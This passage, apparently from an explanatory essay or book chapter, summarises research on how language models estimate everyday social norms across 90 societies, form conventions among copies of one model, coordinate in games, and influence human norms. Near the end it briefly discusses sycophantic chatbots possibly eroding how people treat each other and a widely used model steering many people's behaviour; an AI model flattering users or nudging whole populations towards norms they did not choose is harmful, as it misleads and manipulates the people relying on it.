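| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% | −2.73 | +2.84 |
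| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% | −2.08 | +2.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% | −2.75 | +2.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% | −2.96 | +1.54 |

The comparison favors the models, because they predicted an average while people gave their own ratings. A man who sees nothing wrong with belching at a family dinner, but knows that most people do, counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness mostly report what they take the shared standard to be. A follow-up with the same scenarios, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, answers the objection better by asking 320 people to estimate the population average. The six models it tested still clearly beat the average person, and many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when asked for an average.

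The models also tend to make similar mistakes. All four in the table rated mumbling at the movies as much less appropriate than people did, perhaps because "mumble" usually sounds bad, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while people, probably thinking of hymns and scripture, rated it 6.43. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.29 and 0.60.

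Shared errors limit the benefit of consulting several models. Suppose four models make errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of 0.49, the average for the pairs above. The error of their combined estimate is then about 79 per cent of a single model's, compared with 50 per cent if the errors were independent, and adding more such models could never reduce it below about 70 per cent. The follow-up found that pooling models helped little, whereas pooling people helped a great deal because their errors differ from person to person. Groups that combined people and models did best. *Wisdom from Diversity*, a study of models' responses to headlines chosen to elicit bias, reports that simple averages across models can even make existing biases worse.

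### Ninety societies

A model could know American norms well without knowing how customs differ elsewhere. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

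| Model | Size of differences between societies, as a share of the real size | Correlation with the real differences | Average error | Average tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half and were poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. A correlation of 0.3 for a scenario means that the estimates account for only about 9 per cent of the variation between societies. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models were much better at ranking the scenarios within a society, but a model can do this fairly well by giving similar answers for every country. All four models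 overestimated disapproval, which is why the numbers in the last column are negative.

GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Across the 15 behaviours, the models did best on those that people tend to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about differences in norms for such behaviours, though 15 behaviours are too few to settle this. If they are right, text contains little about everyday norms, such as how loudly to talk on a local bus, just as Vinitsky and colleagues' record of punishments contains little about norms that everybody obeys.

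In a test with 16 societies, asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, but the models still understated the differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

When the researchers named no society, each model's answers closely resembled those it gave for the United States. But they were closer to the actual survey responses of several other societies than to those of Americans. The United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies in closeness, depending on the model.

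The survey is an imperfect benchmark because, on average, 70 per cent of a society's participants were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. However, students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy. The results also do not show whether the models lack the knowledge or fail to use it when asked for a number. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned before answering, had slightly higher correlations than the other two models, so how a model works out its answer may matter.

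How much the errors matter depends on the norm. An AI that slightly misjudges how much laughter a village tolerates at a funeral may cause mild offence. But some customs, such as which side of the road to drive on, have no middle option, so an estimate halfway between two societies is useless. Fortunately, these customs are often the best documented.

### Conventions among copies of a model

Models increasingly deal with each other as well as with people, and they can form conventions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted the experiment in which people named a face. They paired agents at random from a population of 24 copies of one model. Each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same name and losing 50 if not. Its prompt included the results of its last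 five meetings but did not mention a wider population.

The researchers ran the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three generations of Meta's Llama models (2, 3 and 3.1). Populations of every model settled on a single name, and all but those of Llama 2 did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations that chose among all 26 letters.

All the names paid equally well, so one might expect chance to choose among them, as it did between left and right in Lerer and Peysakhovich's groups of simulated drivers. But some names won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference on their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 by reducing the list to two letters, Q and M:

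1. On its first choice, an agent picked M 51 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.
2. An agent that had matched its partner nearly always kept the same letter. One that had failed nearly always switched. The two letters were still about equally common.
3. By the third meeting, agents had different histories, and the model did not treat mirror-image histories alike. An agent that had played M then Q, and met Q then M, picked M 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the opposite history picked Q only 45 per cent of the time.
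4. M's overall share rose to 56 per cent. Agents then met M more often, which gave them more reason to choose it.

A developer who tested agents individually would find no bias in their first choice, yet a population of them would still tend towards M. Both letters are equally good in this game, and a disposition the model acquired in training breaks the tie. In humans, the corresponding disposition may vary from person to person, but copies of one model all share it, so separate populations of them will tend to arrive at the same convention.

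Ashery and colleagues also tested how large a committed minority, made up of agents that always use the other letter, must be to overturn a convention. They cite an experiment with people in which about 25 per cent was enough. Among the models, the required share ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2. Overturning a convention on the favoured letter took a larger minority, and populations of Llama 3.1 that started with the other letter abandoned it without any committed minority. This resembles the theory of rare mistakes, in which a custom that people leave more readily is less likely to last.

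These agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, had short memories, met at random and chose between meaningless letters. The evidence is stronger for the general point that testing one copy can miss a group's bias than for any particular threshold.

### Would models obey a traffic light?

Agents in a naming game have to do the same thing, but Chicken and the relabelled battle of the sexes require them to do different things, which is harder for copies of one model. Two copies that receive the same prompt and always give the most likely answer will both push ahead or both hold back. A coin flip that both can see doesn't help, because they will respond to it in the same way. They need a signal that distinguishes them, such as who arrived first. Choosing at random would sometimes lead them to different actions, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which compares models with people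 in tasks such as naming a letter or a city, reports that models have difficulty randomising.

Acting alike can also benefit both players. If two copies of a model both hold back in Aumann's game of chicken, each gets 6, compared with 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests this kind of coordination by having models play chicken, the battle of the sexes and other games against copies of themselves, without communication or a shared history. It compares their scores with the mixed Nash equilibrium, because a higher score would mean that the copies coordinated through something other than an explicit signal. Their common training is an obvious candidate, similar to the shared business school in Aumann's example. But this coordination may not extend to strangers, just as self-play agents in Hanabi did badly with partners trained separately.

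Even when models share a history, they do not always use it as people do. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option in a repeated battle of the sexes instead of taking turns the way human pairs often do.

According to Liu, Riemer and colleagues in *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, populations of language-model agents often settle on equilibria that are bad for everyone without help. Their remedy is a mediator that learns by reinforcement which equilibrium to steer the group towards. It receives only a measure of the group's welfare and has no access to the agents' internal workings. The mediator is close to Gintis's choreographer, except that his is a product of the society and this one is a separate program with a designer.

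A direct test of correlated equilibrium would repeat Duffy and Feltovich's experiment with language models instead of people. No such test seems to have been published. The most informative condition would be the one in which the device usually told both players to hold back. People often disobeyed it because pushing ahead paid more. A model trained to follow instructions might obey anyway, and a partner who disobeyed could then take advantage of it. With the other devices, obedience alone would not show whether a model was responding to its incentives or just following the prompt.

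A theory of groups that mix people and AI systems must also allow for error on both sides. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) proposes an equilibrium concept for games between the two. In a quantal response model, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner models other agents in much the same way.

### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

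Bicchieri's utility function has separate terms for what a norm prescribes, N, and how much a person cares about it, k. Prediction tests measure only how well a model can estimate N. A model could do this well without following the norm, just as a con artist can know what people find appropriate. To estimate something like k for a model, researchers would have to give the model a goal that conflicts with the norm and see how large a reward or how strong an instruction it takes for the model to break the norm. They would also have to vary what they tell the model about other people's conduct, to see whether its compliance depends on empirical and normative expectations, as Bicchieri's theory requires.

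A model that followed human norms might still not do what people want, because people may hold it to a different standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) applied Krupka and Weber's method to a dictator game in which either a person or a language model divided the money. Participants judged the same divisions as less appropriate overall when the model made them, although the most appropriate division was the same in both cases. Models learn mostly from writing about how people should treat each other, so they may not learn how much less leeway people will give a machine.

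### When people learn norms from models

A model that people consult can change the expectations that sustain a norm. Suppose 90 per cent of the people in a town disapprove of jumping queues, against 50 per cent in the world as a whole. A model that halves the gap between the town and the world, as the models in the 90-society test roughly did, would put the town's figure at 70 per cent. If a resident queues only when she thinks at least 80 per cent of people object to queue-jumping, she would stop queuing if she trusted the model. If enough people did the same, others might come to care less about queues, which would make the model's estimate more accurate. The effect would probably be strongest on newcomers, who have seen less of what their neighbours do, and on norms that people rarely see in action.

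A model could also correct mistaken expectations. The Oregon landlords underestimated how many others would rent to unmarried couples, and an accurate estimate might have changed what they did. A model would be less help to the women who wear a veil because each thinks the others expect it. They keep their doubts to themselves, so those doubts are missing from the text that models learn from, and a model would report the public norm and reinforce the mistake. The tilt towards disapproval in all four models could also reinforce such norms, since people who overestimate disapproval are slower to abandon a norm they dislike.

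Chatbots are always available and compliant, and people can be rude to them without consequence. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that people who get used to this may carry the habit into conversations with each other, which they call "norm leakage". They cite early evidence of short-term effects, but the long-term claim is still a hypothesis. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, researchers at the University of Southern California raise a related worry that widely used models could standardise how people communicate and understand culture.

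Models' judgments of individual people could also affect cooperation. In Gintis's helping game, Alice has to decide whether Bob's refusal to help Carole was selfish or a fair punishment. If everyone asked a model about such cases, its answers would determine who received help. Pires (2025) reports that models differ in such judgments, and that the differences can significantly affect how common cooperation is. Prompts can change the judgments, so whoever writes the prompts has some control over the norm.

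A model's errors become more serious when many people rely on it. Suppose each of three employers wrongly rejects a good candidate 10 per cent of the time. All three reject her once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in ten if they use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each of them.

### Which norms should an AI follow?

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues define a behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning suggests it. Sanctions here include any words or signs that encourage or discourage a behaviour, from a fine to a raised eyebrow. The theory covers both norms that people can state and norms that they can't. It also separates dealings with strangers, where general norms apply, from those with friends and family, where what is appropriate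 depends on the history of the relationship. An AI built on this theory would try to learn what people in a particular setting encourage and discourage, instead of looking for one set of values that everyone shares.

Identifying norms by patterns of sanctions works well for silly rules, since people can enforce a rule that serves no purpose. It would also explain why a model's single default profile is a poor guide, because that average is not the norm in any setting. But sanctions are an incomplete guide, since people rarely have to enforce a norm that everybody obeys. Bicchieri's theory also allows that some people comply because they accept others' expectations as legitimate, even without the threat of sanctions.

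Some theorists in this tradition also describe people as completing patterns, much as language models do. On this view, a person acts on a sense of what someone like them does in such a situation, without calculating payoffs. This would explain why most norm-following is so automatic. It fits less well with the laboratory evidence on signals, where people given the same kind of recommendation followed it far more often when it served their interests.

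A model may also accurately learn a norm that is unjust. Suppose a plain sneetch asks a model how much to demand from a starred one. If the starred sneetches all demand 6, her best reply is 4, and a helpful model that has learned the local norm will recommend it. This is good advice for each plain sneetch who asks, but together the answers keep the unequal norm going. If the same model advised all of them to insist on 5, the starred sneetches would soon learn to demand less, but until then the plain sneetches who insisted would get nothing.

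A widely used model could thus deliberately get many people to change at once, as the natural foot societies did in China. But the societies' members had promised each other to change, whereas the sneetches would be following advice whose drawbacks they might not know. Under the contractualist proposal described earlier, an AI should reason about what the people affected would agree to, which would lead it to favour the equal split here. But the model would need to know what those people want, and the evidence from 90 societies suggests that it would often judge them to be more like Americans than they are.
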